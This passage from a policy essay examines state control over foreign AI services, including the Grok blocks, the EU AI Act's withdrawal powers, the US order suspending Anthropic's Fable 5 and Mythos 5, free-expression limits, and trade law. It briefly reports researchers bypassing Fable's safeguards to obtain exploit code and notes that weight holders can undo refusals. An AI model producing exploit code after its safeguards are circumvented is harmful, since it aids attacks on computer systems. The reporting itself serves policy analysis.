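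A block can cost a company a lot of money even if some users get round it. Suppose country A blocks the chatbot, and 20% of its 3 million users there, or 600,000 people, keep using it anyway. If revenue falls in line with the number of users, the provider loses 80% of the €100 million a year it earns in A, or about €4.6 million over three weeks. It would probably add a €1 million filter to avoid this loss, but it wouldn't spend €200 million on retraining its main model.

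Bargaining of this kind works best when the government wants something specific that the provider can easily grant, as the three governments did. It works less well against a provider that earns little in the country or considers the disputed feature the main purpose of its product. Blocking the service also takes it away from 2.4 million people in A, most of whom were using it harmlessly, so A has to consider their right to information as well. RSIS (2026), from a Singapore school of international studies, interprets the blocks as a sign that Southeast Asian states are becoming early movers in AI regulation. Companies may take these states' later threats more seriously, but they may also learn that a well-written letter is enough to satisfy a government.

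### The EU's power to withdraw a model

The EU can threaten exclusion from a much larger market. The European Commission's *Article 93* gives the text of the AI Act that allows the Commission, where "necessary and appropriate", to ask the provider of a general-purpose model to do any of the following:

- comply with the act's basic duties, such as keeping technical documents and appointing a representative
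- reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a serious and substantiated concern about it
- restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

The third power is the most drastic, but its use need only be necessary and appropriate. As with an evaluation, the AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. The Southeast Asian governments did something similar with Grok, but they relied on a promise in a letter, which is much harder to enforce than one made binding by a formal decision.

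"Withdraw" and "recall" come from the law on physical products. Elsewhere in the act, withdrawing an AI system means stopping its further supply, and recalling it means getting it back, taking it out of service or disabling it for those who already have it. For a model behind an API, a provider could do both within hours by refusing requests from customers in the EU. If the provider has published the weights, it can take down its download page, but it can't recall the copies on other people's computers.

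Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to withdraw a model but can't switch it off itself. A provider that refuses risks a fine under Article 101, so one with a large European business would have strong reason to comply. A provider with little business there could respond as DeepSeek did in Italy. Even full compliance would remove the model only from the EU market and leave customers in A and B unaffected, because the act defines making a model available as supplying it in that market.

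Under Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation it adopted in July 2026, the European Commission may order interim measures before it opens proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the act protects. It needs only a *prima facie* finding that the provider has broken the act, meaning that the evidence points that way before a full investigation. The measures can include keeping a model off the market.

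Suppose the Commission learns on a Friday that a new model gives detailed help with attacks on hospital computers, and that its provider skipped a required risk assessment. A complete evaluation might take months. Under Article 5(3), the Commission could stop the model's sale in the EU over the weekend and investigate afterwards. If the Commission were wrong, the provider would have lost sales and its customers would have lost their tools needlessly. Suspending only the model's hacking abilities would do less damage, and the article's wording could be read to allow such an order.

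A provider could challenge the Commission's power to order interim measures. The AI Act lets the Commission "request" withdrawal, while the implementing regulation lets it "order" interim measures. The regulation relies on two articles of the act that authorise detailed rules for evaluations and for proceedings on fines, and neither obviously includes a power to ban a model. The regulation's recitals explain several other provisions but don't mention interim measures. The Commission could reply that proceedings on fines would be pointless if the damage happened before they began, but courts usually want a clearer basis for such a severe measure. Article 5(3) also sets no time limit. By early December 2026, the Commission had not used the power against OpenAI or Anthropic, so neither had reason to challenge it.

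### Exclusion at home and shutdown everywhere

The argument from governing capacity supports keeping a service out when it does serious harm and milder measures have failed. Malaysia fits the argument well because it sent two notices before imposing a temporary block. Italy moved faster and ordered DeepSeek to stop two days after first questioning the company, but DeepSeek had denied that the law applied to it, which left little to discuss. The argument does not support A in keeping a block after the provider has fixed the problem, so all three Grok blocks should have ended when reliable safeguards were in place.

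Under the argument from self-determination, A's people might also exclude the chatbot that steers their debate about schools, because its provider has refused to remove the instruction, which would have been a milder remedy. They would have to decide this through institutions that let them change their minds later.

Neither argument easily supports an order to stop the system everywhere. People in C may use the same chatbot for homework and holiday plans, and A's government does not need to take it away from them to carry out its own tasks. If A's people could close a service in C because of its effect on A, C's people would lose the control over their common life that A's people claim for themselves.

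The case of the woman in Jakarta shows why exclusion can still be too little. Her government has a duty to protect her, even though the person who made the image was in Australia. That duty gives Indonesia a good moral reason to demand that xAI refuse to make such images of Indonesian residents, wherever the user is. A model can't tell from a photograph where someone lives, so xAI could comply only by refusing to make them of anyone. This would be a worldwide rule, but users elsewhere had no right to make such images, and X has already adopted much of the rule for edited images. Indonesia's reason applies only to this feature and doesn't justify closing Grok.

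Self-determination adds less to her case, because the injury is mainly to her and not to Indonesians as a people. It would matter more if foreigners used a chatbot to flood A with fake recordings before an election. On Young's view, A's people could then insist on negotiating common rules with the provider and with the peoples whose members used the service, but they couldn't decide alone whether it should exist.

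Suppose instead that an AI agent running in B breaks into A's power network. Nobody in A is using the agent as a service, so A can't protect itself by blocking a website and needs someone to stop the agent in B. Under the Corfu Channel rule, A has a claim against B if B knows about the attack and lets it continue. The Trail Smelter arbitration, which ended in 1941, suggests how far that claim goes. The tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a smelter in British Columbia that had damaged farmland in Washington State, but it let the smelter keep operating with limits on its emissions. By the same reasoning, B would have to stop the agent and prevent further attacks, but would have to shut down the whole model only if nothing less would end the danger.

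If B refused to act, A might consider disabling the machines through a cyberattack. This would normally be unlawful. International law recognises a narrow plea of necessity, under which a state may break an obligation if doing so is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent peril and doesn't seriously harm another state's essential interests. The plea might cover disabling the one server from which the agent was attacking A's power network, but almost certainly not destroying a data centre that also ran hospital systems in C.

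## May the provider's home state cut off foreign users?

The government of the provider's home state, B, can stop a model even when the government of the users' state, A, can't reach it. B could end the service in A with one letter to the provider, without sending an officer across a border. The United States sent such a letter about two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, and the company switched them off for everyone.

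### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released both models, two versions of the same system, on 9 June. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners who used it to defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) says that Amazon's chief executive reportedly told the Treasury secretary about the findings, and that a 24-hour scramble followed.

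At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. According to NewsTimes' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), the company needed a licence until further notice to provide either model to any "foreign person" anywhere, and faced criminal and civil penalties for disobeying. The rule covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, as its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, so it disabled both models for Americans too but kept its older models online.

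Lutnick cited national security and laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military intelligence could use, but gave no details. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood the concern to be a way of bypassing Fable's safeguards. It objected that the flaws found this way were minor and that other public models could find them without any bypass. It argued that if such a narrow failure justified a recall, no leading company could release a new model. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent and fair process set out in statute.

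Anthropic later reported that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. The company had an interest in that result, but it weakens the case for singling out Fable. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) finds some factual basis for the order in the models' reported offensive abilities, but says it is unprecedented to require a licence for every foreigner, whatever the country or use. Mythos could be dangerous in the wrong hands even if the Amazon finding provided little evidence about whether Fable was.

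On 26 June, Lutnick let a list of approved American organisations use Mythos again, along with their foreign employees. The rest of the order ended on 30 June, and access began returning the next day. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, under the terms, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, help write standards for later models, and tell the government about malicious use. The company also promised officials earlier access to its most advanced models and trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but refuses harmless programming requests more often.

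The Commerce Department kept its power to do the same again. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs its export control bureau, told a House committee that companies now knew about the "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models, according to S&P Global (2026). At the government's request, OpenAI had already restricted GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. By mid-July officials were deciding which organisations could use the newest models, according to the CNBC report *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), although the White House denied that it approved releases.

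The US government also tried to control who could inspect the models. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the White House wanted to examine new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the British institute did. By 11 October, it had dropped a request that the companies withhold unreleased models from the institute, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Britain's access depended on the US government, which wasn't a party to the access agreement.

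### Reactions abroad

G7 leaders met in France three days after the order. Newsday (2026) reports that President Macron said it was a "good thing" that Washington recognised the dangers of such models but called its response "strictly nationalist". He also warned that American AI companies could lose value if their government switched off access. In a speech published on his official website, PMINDIA, Prime Minister Modi argued that no country is secure online unless all are, and that democratic nations should therefore have these models to protect their essential systems. Macron appealed to America's commercial interest and Modi to a shared interest in security, but neither claimed in these remarks that anyone had a legal right to the models.

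Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital policy official, went to Washington to sign up to Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains, according to *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (Reiners, 2026). His main request was guaranteed access to advanced American chips and models, but the EU did not get even an informal guarantee.

Reiners nevertheless considers the fear of a "kill switch" overblown, arguing that officials reacted hastily to an alleged security problem with the only tool they had. Reiners adds that the White House could coerce its allies in ways that did less damage to America's most profitable companies. That is a good reason to doubt that the order was a threat to Europe, but another hasty reaction would still leave A's taxpayers without answers, whether or not B meant to hurt them. Reiners also thinks Washington should guarantee access.

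In *The Digital Sovereignty Trap*, Helberg, the US under secretary of state who designed Pax Silica, argues that countries shouldn't try to build everything themselves. If forty governments each paid for a national cloud and a national model, he argues, they would get forty copies of last year's technology, each in a market too small to support it. The United States had no major maker of 5G network equipment, so its companies bought the equipment from allies and made their money on the software that runs over it. Helberg thinks other countries should likewise build on shared technology and keep what they learn from using it.

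The economic argument is plausible for A, which probably couldn't afford to develop a leading model. But the 5G comparison leaves out the danger that Macron described. A radio mast that an American operator has bought stands in America and keeps working for some time if the seller's government changes its mind, whereas a cloud model can stop the same day. Reiners observes that Helberg doesn't address why Europeans want technological sovereignty.

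### What entitles the home state to give the order

B has the least controversial grounds for regulating the provider, because the company and its machines are based in B. The argument from governing capacity supports B's right to cut off foreign users just as it supports A's right to block a chatbot. B has to protect its people, and someone in A could use a powerful hacking model against B's hospitals. It would also be odd to require B to keep exporting a service that A is free to refuse.

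Under that argument, B has authority in proportion to its need, and the June order went far beyond any need that officials explained. A rule aimed at hostile intelligence services doesn't obviously have to cover British safety testers or engineers already working for the company. Anthropic could perhaps have blocked Fable's answers about software flaws while it built the new filter, and left the model available for everything else. Kessler said the government made its own assessment of the risks. That assessment might answer this objection, but no one outside the government can read it.

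The licence rule also covered re-export, meaning the transfer of a controlled item from one foreign country to another. If a company in C built the model into its bookkeeping program, it might need B's permission to keep serving customers in A. B would then be regulating dealings between a company in C and customers in A, and its claim to do that is weaker than its claim to regulate its own provider.

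Self-determination supports B's people in deciding what their country exports, provided they decide through institutions they can follow and correct. Lutnick's private letter to one company meets that condition poorly. On 18 June, four members of Congress from both parties asked what the legal basis was, whether officials had first given the company a chance to fix the problem, and what it would take to lift the order (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Kessler later confirmed that other departments hadn't formally reviewed the order and said the law didn't require them to. This failing mainly wrongs Americans, so A's people can't claim it as their own grievance, though they would benefit if Congress corrected it.

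American law may not have allowed the order. Rasser cites a Harvard Law Review analysis which points out that when a foreigner sends a question to a model on an American server, the software never leaves the country, so it's unclear what anyone has exported. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with developers in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that no existing export classification covers access to a model in the cloud (TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*). A victory for such a customer could also help A's tax office. But Congress could pass a clearer law the following month, so A would be safe only as long as B's legislature didn't change the law.

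### Why the embargo on Nicaragua was not intervention

A's lawyers might argue that cutting off the tax office is intervention in A's domestic affairs. The Nicaragua judgment is against them, since the International Court of Justice did not count America's economic measures as intervention. Nicaragua's lawyers had accepted that some of the measures were lawful individually but argued that the measures were unlawful together. The Court rejected this argument without giving reasons.

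The likely reason appears later in the judgment, where the Court discussed the two countries' 1956 treaty of friendship and commerce. It said that a state need not continue trade longer than it sees fit, unless a treaty or other specific duty requires it to. Aid is even more clearly voluntary. If a state has no duty to supply something, cutting it off may do great harm but does not deprive the other state of anything it had a right to.

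The Court did hold that the embargo violated the treaty, because it ended trade so abruptly. Either party could end the treaty on a year's notice, but the United States announced the embargo on the same day it gave notice. The treaty exempted measures necessary to protect essential security interests, but the Court wasn't convinced that the embargo was necessary. Many later trade agreements exempt whatever a government itself *considers* necessary, which leaves judges much less to examine.

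The ruling on intervention is hard to reconcile with the Court's own emphasis on coercion, because the United States plainly hoped the embargo would change Nicaragua's policies. The Friendly Relations Declaration also says that no state may use economic measures to force another to give up the exercise of its sovereign rights. A could rely on that wording if B threatened to withdraw the model unless A repealed its disclosure rule. But it wouldn't help against an order like the one in June, which made no demand on any foreign government, so France couldn't have regained access to Fable by changing a French law.

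Without a treaty, A probably has no legal claim against B. A may have a claim against the provider under the tax office's contract, but such contracts often excuse a supplier whose government orders it to stop work.

### Reliance and fair notice

Suppose B's order arrives at the start of the month before A's filing deadline and lasts 18 days. The tax office expects 50,000 enquiries in those 30 days. Its staff answer 1,000 a day and the model about 667, so 12,000 enquiries go unanswered before the model returns. If the staff can answer 200 more a day by working overtime, the backlog is 8,400. Clearing it at 200 a day takes another 42 days, which ends a month after the deadline.

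The actual order would probably have done less damage, because Anthropic's older models were still available and the tax office could have switched to one of them. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig told customers to find all software that called the suspended models and to consider whether a substitute needed new checks before use. An office that had prepared for such a switch might lose two days instead of 18.

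Fable had also been public for only three days. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reports that Legion told the court the model was "integral to building and operating its platform" and that the harm was existential. It is hard to believe that Legion depended so deeply on a three-day-old product, unless it means that it had planned its business around Anthropic's models in general. A tax office that has used one model for two years has a much stronger claim.

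Reliance doesn't normally create a duty to keep supplying someone. A café that depends on the baker next door can't stop the baker from retiring. This changes when the supplier has encouraged the dependence. If a landowner talks a neighbour out of digging a well by offering to share water, the landowner needn't provide water for ever, but should give the neighbour time to dig.

The United States has done much to encourage other countries to depend on American AI. Helberg advises them against building what already exists. The American AI Exports Program offers groups of American companies financing support, preferential export licences and help in winning foreign customers, according to GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026). Kerry argues in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* (2026) that the June order damaged this effort. The order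 also gives foreign customers a moral complaint, because a government that asks them to depend on its companies should take that dependence into account.

Foreign users can fairly ask for notice. Malaysia's regulator sent X two notices over several days before it blocked Grok, while Anthropic's customers learned of the June order when the models stopped working. B can object that a warning about a dangerous model also warns criminals, who would use the remaining time. That is a good reason to act quickly when the danger is real and immediate, but it doesn't excuse B from giving reasons afterwards, and it doesn't apply when B cuts off A over a trade dispute.

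### The power to cut off as a wrong in itself

On Pettit's account of domination, B has power over A's tax office even in years when it sends no letter, because the office can use the model only as long as B's officials allow it. An essay in Tech Policy Press, *The Open Internet Was Always American. Now It's a Weapon*, argues that much of the world tolerated America's central place in the internet because the United States used its power with relative restraint. Pettit would say that this was still domination, despite the restraint. On that view, the domination continued after the June order ended, even though the interference had stopped.

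A critic could object that, by this reasoning, every exporter dominates its customers. B could also stop selling tractors to A, and few people would call that a loss of freedom. The difference is one of degree, because a farmer keeps the tractors already bought and can buy the next one elsewhere, whereas the tax office loses everything at once. If the tax office can move to an equally good model from C within two days, B has little power over it. Switching to another provider in B helps much less, because B's government can tell that provider to cut off service too.

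The theory also does not give A a permanent right to the model. If A could compel B's company to serve it whatever the danger, A would have the kind of power over B that it objects to. On this view, B has a duty to make its power answerable to somebody, for example by publishing the grounds for a cut-off, giving reasons, and letting foreign customers challenge the decision before a court or a joint body. Rasser proposes a statutory agency to review the security of advanced models, with remedies in proportion to the problem and, eventually, mutual recognition between allies. Such an agency would protect A's tax office better than a friendly commerce secretary in B would, even if no one from A sat on it.

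### Guarantees and lists of trusted partners

An access guarantee would have to be narrower than the EU might like, because no government can sensibly promise to keep a model available if that model turns out to help people make weapons. B could promise that the tax office will always have some adequate model, such as the previous version, and that B won't cut off service to gain an advantage in an unrelated dispute. Anthropic's older models would have met the first promise in June.

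The notice period in the guarantee could depend on the reason for the cut-off. If the tax office needs 60 days to test and install a replacement, B could give it 60 days' notice of any ordinary policy change. For an urgent security problem, B could act at once but limit the order to the dangerous function where possible and send written reasons within, say, three days. In a treaty, these promises would give A a claim that it lacks under general international law. The treaty should let a neutral tribunal decide whether a security problem was real, because otherwise B could avoid the notice period by claiming one.

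B will want something in return. An EU official told Axios that the bloc's "sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation" (*Trump puts allies on notice*, 2026). A should take the same position on its disclosure rule. If A gave up its power to regulate the model in order to keep using it, it would secure the tax office's service by making the rest of its people more dependent on B.

At the G7 summit, officials discussed letting a limited number of "trusted partners" use the restricted American models. Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) reports that these could be countries or companies. If B approves companies rather than countries, A's largest bank might get access while its tax office doesn't. Lutnick's letter of 26 June also used the term, for American organisations that the government had chosen.

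Such a scheme can distinguish an ally's hospital from a hostile army, which a worldwide ban can't. But B could remove names from its list, so partners would have a new reason not to annoy it. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that partners should take part in the process and apply similar standards, "rather than having something that gets imposed." A accounts for 2% of the provider's revenue and has little to bargain with, so published criteria would help it more than a seat at a summit. A's office would qualify if it protected its accounts, reported misuse and passed an inspection, and B would have to show which criterion the office had failed before removing it.

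### Writing sovereignty into the model

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers a much more serious fear than losing access to a tax chatbot. Other powers may come to believe that the United States will use very advanced AI to threaten their survival, and may go to war to prevent it. The paper discusses how the United States could credibly promise not to use AI this way. One suggestion is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how a model should behave, and to train models to follow them.

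A model that respected every state's sovereignty could give the users' state, A, some protection against misuse by the provider's home state, B. If an agency in B told the model to corrupt A's tax records, the model might refuse. But it would not prevent a cut-off, because B would give that order to the people who run the accounts and servers, who don't need the model's help to close an account. Such a model would presumably have to respect B's export laws too.

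A also couldn't be sure that the model would refuse. Training doesn't reliably produce the behaviour a specification describes, and anyone with the weights can easily undo a model's refusals. Patell and Guest point out that a foreign government would have to verify that the models it knew about were restrained and that there were no secret ones. They therefore treat a sovereignty clause mainly as a signal of good intentions, one that would be harder to reverse if institutions protected it.

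Their analysis of promises in general is more useful to A. They give two reasons why a promise of restraint may not last. The state that makes it may become so powerful that breaking it would do the state little harm, and its intentions may change, because governments and the people in them change. Washington reversed its policy on Britain's testers within about three weeks of the first reports, which shows how fast intentions can change. Spending money in advance does not prove a state's sincerity, because a state that planned to break its word would spend the money too. The penalty has to fall only on a state that breaks its promise, so Patell and Guest suggest a deposit that the state would then forfeit.

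They doubt that any deposit could be large enough when the prize is dominance over all rivals. The tax office's problem is far smaller. If temporary staff cost €15 per enquiry, answering the 12,000 enquiries the model missed would cost €180,000. B could deposit €1 million with a neutral bank and let A draw on it to cover the costs of any cut-off without the agreed notice. B could still stop a dangerous model overnight, and A could use the deposit to pay staff to answer the phones.

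## What limits do users' rights and other countries' interests place on national control?

A's government can cut residents off from the chatbot as easily as B's can. Even where A has authority over the service, it has duties to the service's users and to other countries. Users' main legal protection comes from the same treaty that gives peoples a right to self-determination.

### The right to information "regardless of frontiers"

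Article 19 of the United Nations' *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966) protects everyone's right to hold opinions and their freedom to seek, receive and impart information "regardless of frontiers". A resident of A who asks a chatbot a question is exercising the freedom to seek information, even if the answer comes from B. The chatbot itself has no rights under the article.

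The right to hold opinions has no exceptions. A state may restrict freedom of expression only if the restriction passes the three tests explained in the UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 34* (2011).

- Legality: a published law must describe the restriction precisely enough for people to know what it forbids, and it may not give officials unlimited discretion.
- Legitimate aim: the restriction must protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or morals.
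- Necessity: the state must show a direct and immediate connection between the expression and the threat, and choose the least intrusive measure that would work.

The list of aims is closed, and it doesn't include sovereignty, self-determination or helping a local AI company. To justify a restriction, A therefore has to show that the restriction serves a listed aim, such as protecting its residents' right to vote, which the committee accepts as one of the "rights of others".

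The covenant binds only states that have joined it, and China, for example, has signed but not ratified it. A state may also suspend freedom of expression in an officially declared emergency that threatens the nation's life, but only as far as the emergency strictly requires. Individuals can, however, enforce Article 19 through a complaints procedure that they can't use for self-determination. If A has accepted this procedure, a resident who has tried A's courts without success can complain to the committee about a block. The committee's findings carry weight, although they aren't strictly binding.

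### A block, a content rule and an audit

A full block is the hardest restriction to justify under the necessity test. The UN Human Rights Committee says that restrictions on websites should generally target specific content, and that generic bans on sites and systems are incompatible with Article 19. Suppose one in 200 of the chatbot's conversations in A concerns schools. A block meant to stop the provider from steering parents away from A's language would also end 199 other conversations for each one about schools. The European Court of Human Rights ruled on a similar problem in 2012. A Turkish court had blocked all of Google Sites to suppress one page, and the European Court held that this violated the rights of a man whose own site was blocked as a result.

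A's best defence is that it can't separate the slanted answers from the others. The committee allows a ban on a newspaper only if the paper contains unlawful material that can't be separated from the rest. Encryption prevents A from removing individual answers, so if the provider refuses to remove the instruction, A can only block everything or nothing. A temporary block might then be allowed if the harm was serious and the block ended once the provider gave in, as the Grok blocks did.

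A ban on sexual images of real people made without their consent would pass, because it protects the rights of others and restricts other users very little. But a rule requiring the chatbot to give the official account of A's war of independence would fail, because the committee rejects general bans on mistaken opinions about the past.

Rules that protect a language are harder to judge. Canada lost a case before the committee over a Quebec law that banned outdoor commercial advertising in any language but French. The committee thought Quebec could protect French in less restrictive ways, for example by requiring signs in both languages. By that reasoning, A could perhaps require the chatbot to offer A's language to schoolchildren but couldn't forbid it to answer them in B's.

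A's disclosure rule is easier to defend because it gives users more information, and users' rights even provide a reason for it. In October 2025, four international experts on free expression, from the UN and three regional bodies, adopted the OSCE's *Joint Declaration on AI, Freedom of Expression and Media Freedom*. They argue that AI intrudes on the absolute right to form opinions when it manipulates people without their consent. A secret instruction to discourage parents from choosing A's schools comes close to such manipulation.

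An audit demand passes the three tests most easily because nobody loses access to an answer. The declaration recommends that states set up ways to test how AI affects free expression and make the detailed findings accessible. But an audit that collects residents' chats affects their right to privacy under Article 17 of the covenant, so A should use its own test questions where it can. An audit can also turn into censorship. If inspectors repeatedly ask who started the war and mark some opinions as faults, the provider will soon learn which answer satisfies them. Publishing the marking criteria would help expose this. If the provider refuses the audit and A blocks the service in response, the block must separately pass the three tests.

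### Does "AI sovereignty" serve censorship?

Governments can control what people learn from chatbots by funding their own, without closing any. *An Uncertain Future for the Global Internet* (2025), by the American democracy organisation Freedom House, warns that state investment in "AI sovereignty", meaning control over AI systems, data and cloud computing, could strengthen censorship and surveillance in repressive states. The study covers internet freedom in 72 countries, home to 89% of the world's internet users, between June 2024 and May 2025. It scores each country out of 100 on 21 indicators of access, content limits and violations of users' rights.

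| Country | What Freedom House found | What it fears |
|---|---|---|
| China and Vietnam | Rules require chatbots to follow the Communist Party line on sensitive topics | Censorship built into models |
| Thailand | A state agency released a model trained to understand Thai culture | Censorship of criticism of the monarchy in the name of culture |
| United Arab Emirates | The leading AI company has apparent ties to surveillance firms | More effective monitoring of critics |
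| Russia and Belarus | A joint plan for AI based on "fundamental and traditional values" | Further isolation from the global internet |
| Iran | A national AI platform designed to work without the global internet | The same |

None of Freedom House's 21 indicators measures AI sovereignty, so the scores can't show that investment in AI made any country less free. China and Vietnam already have rules for chatbots, but Freedom House describes only a risk in Thailand and reports no test of the model's answers. All these governments restricted speech before they invested in AI.

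Iran's platform suggests how such an investment could make repression easier. A government that cuts off the internet also disrupts its own offices and businesses, and local substitutes reduce that disruption. *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026), Freedom House's next annual report, describes a shutdown in Iran that lasted about 88 days. Russia has drawn up a register of services that internet providers should keep running during shutdowns, including state media and a state-owned messaging app, and a state chatbot would be a natural addition.

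The new report covers only 38 countries, but it adds examples of governments misusing rules about AI content. In February 2026, India required platforms to label AI-generated content and gave them three hours instead of 36 to remove anything the authorities flag, which leaves little time to check whether the authorities are right. In the Mexican state of San Luis Potosí, the authorities used a new law against AI-generated disinformation to detain two online journalists, who had apparently reported on a video in which a gang accused the governor of corruption. The governor said the video was AI-generated. Both laws address real problems, but the Mexican one seems to have let officials treat an accusation against the governor as a crime before anyone had established whether it was false.

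Not every national AI project is suspect. *Human Rights at Risk in the Sprint Toward AI Sovereignty*, a Just Security article by two of the 2025 report's authors, accepts that states have a genuine interest in how AI systems handle sensitive government data, and that models reflecting local culture are sensible. A's tax office could have good reasons to run its own model. The danger would be greater if the same ministry also decided which other chatbots people could use.

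### Companies also decide what people may read

Even if A leaves the chatbot alone, the provider's rules still restrict what it tells A's residents. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) shares Lazar's objection that nobody has authorised the companies to make such rules, and adds that appeals and well-written policies can make the rules less arbitrary but can't give the companies that authority. UN News (2026) reports that in June Irene Khan, the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression, accused many states of using digital tools to suppress dissent, and technology "oligarchs" of manipulating online spaces for profit.

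Article 19 allows A to intervene in some cases. The UN Human Rights Committee says states should protect people from private acts that impair free expression, to the extent that the right can apply between private parties. It also says they should prevent private media groups from becoming dominant enough to harm the diversity of views. If one foreign chatbot became most residents' main source of news, A could reasonably make it easier for them to switch to another.

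Abiri wants public institutions to write the rules or at least bind the companies that do, to give reasons that local people understand, and to provide impartial review. These requirements are good but not enough, because Abiri uses "legitimacy" to mean that people accept a power as rightful. A popular government could win that acceptance for a ban on criticising the army, and the ban would still violate the critics' rights.

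State rules are also harder to escape than a company's. If one of five chatbots available in A won't discuss the war of independence, people can ask the other four. If A's government orders all five to avoid the subject, people are left with VPNs and books. The difference is smaller if all five run on the same provider's model, since that company could then block the subject on all of them. A's case for restraining a company therefore gets stronger as real alternatives disappear, but it mainly supports giving people more choice, and only rarely supports replacing the company's forbidden topics with the government's.

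### When one country's rule changes everyone's service

A country's rule affects people elsewhere when a provider obeys it by changing the service for them too. China's rules cover chatbots offered to the public on the mainland, but journalists in Western countries found in January 2025 that DeepSeek's app also refused to discuss the 1989 killings at Tiananmen Square with them. Just Security reports that a later test by the research lab Gazzetta found that DeepSeek's chatbot had more information about Chinese labour organising than Gemini or ChatGPT did, but suppressed it more aggressively.

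Providers can respond differently to a big market's rules. When the GDPR took effect in 2018, Microsoft extended the main rights under it to consumers worldwide. Facebook moved the contracts of about 1.5 billion users outside Europe from its Irish company to its American one, which put those users beyond the GDPR's reach. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the worldwide spread of European rules the "Brussels effect" and explains that it depends partly on how easily a company can divide its product between markets.

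Suppose the EU requires a strict filter on medical answers, and a separate European version of the chatbot would cost the provider €3 million a year. If the provider used the filter everywhere, it would lose a tenth of its business in A, and with it €2 million of its €20 million annual profit there. If it lost nothing elsewhere, it would save €1 million by giving everyone the European version. A's people might have good reasons to prefer the old answers, perhaps because A has few doctors, but the provider would count only the customers who would leave.

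Separate filters and instructions for each country solve part of this problem. But a provider can't easily vary what the model learned in training, because users everywhere normally share one set of weights. Location checks are also sometimes wrong, and they don't help with an order based on nationality, like the American one in June.

Country-specific settings also take away one reason providers can give for refusing to censor. A provider with only one version can tell a repressive government that complying would mean censoring the whole world, and that it would rather leave the country. This argument doesn't work if the provider already has a separate version for each country and can quickly censor just one. That is a real drawback, but a single version doesn't reliably protect people either, as DeepSeek's foreign users found.

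How far a national rule should reach depends on what it does. If a government wants to limit what its people may read, the rule should apply only within its borders, where people can at least hold that government responsible. A fix that stops a model from helping people attack hospitals can apply everywhere, since nobody loses anything they had a right to. In either case, the provider should tell users when a national rule has changed an answer and which country made the rule. People in one country could then see that they were missing something because of another country's law.

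Users in C would have little legal recourse against A, however. The covenant requires a state to protect the rights of people within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction, which generally won't include a user in C whose answers change because of A's law. C's own government has to protect that user. A can help by writing its rule so that the provider can comply by offering a local version. If the provider then changes the service for everyone anyway, users' complaint is mainly with the provider.

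### Regulation or protectionism?

B's government may suspect that A's real aim is to help a local rival. It may also accuse A of protectionism over any rule that costs its provider money. According to Dawn's *Freedom of expression ‘shrinking dangerously’*, Khan criticised Washington's efforts to influence how other countries regulate AI and technology companies.

The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), which binds members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), offers a more neutral test. Its most-favoured-nation rule, which covers nearly all services, forbids A from treating suppliers from B worse than those from C. Its national treatment rule forbids A from treating foreign suppliers worse than its own, but only in sectors that A has agreed to open. In those sectors, A also may not cap foreign ownership unless it reserved the right to do so. These rules matter because some governments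 now demand full operational control of cloud services, and in some cases majority local ownership, according to CSIS's *Sovereign Cloud–Sovereign AI Conundrum*.

General exceptions allow a state to depart from these rules where necessary to protect public morals or public order, or to enforce laws on matters such as fraud and personal privacy. The state must not use these exceptions for arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination or as a disguised restriction on trade. A separate exception covers essential security interests in circumstances such as war or another international emergency.

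Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean state with an online betting industry, tested the general exceptions by challenging American bans on remote gambling. In 2005 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that the bans were necessary to protect public morals or public order. The United States still lost in part, because another American law appeared to let domestic companies take remote bets on horse races. By the same reasoning, A could ban chatbots that misuse personal data, but only if it also acted against local companies that did the same.

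How far GATS covers AI services is less certain. Governments made most of their commitments in the 1990s, using a classification that didn't mention chatbots. A chatbot probably falls under computer services, which many countries opened. But a state could argue that a tool for making videos belongs with audiovisual services, which far fewer countries opened. The Appellate Body has applied old categories to new technology. In 2009 it held that China's commitment on distributing sound recordings covered distribution over the internet.

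Some newer trade agreements limit when governments can audit software. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada forbids a government to demand source code or algorithms as a condition of selling software, but lets regulators require them for a specific investigation. A state bound by a similar rule could inspect an AI provider's code after finding evidence of slanted answers, but couldn't demand code from every foreign company as a condition of entering its market.

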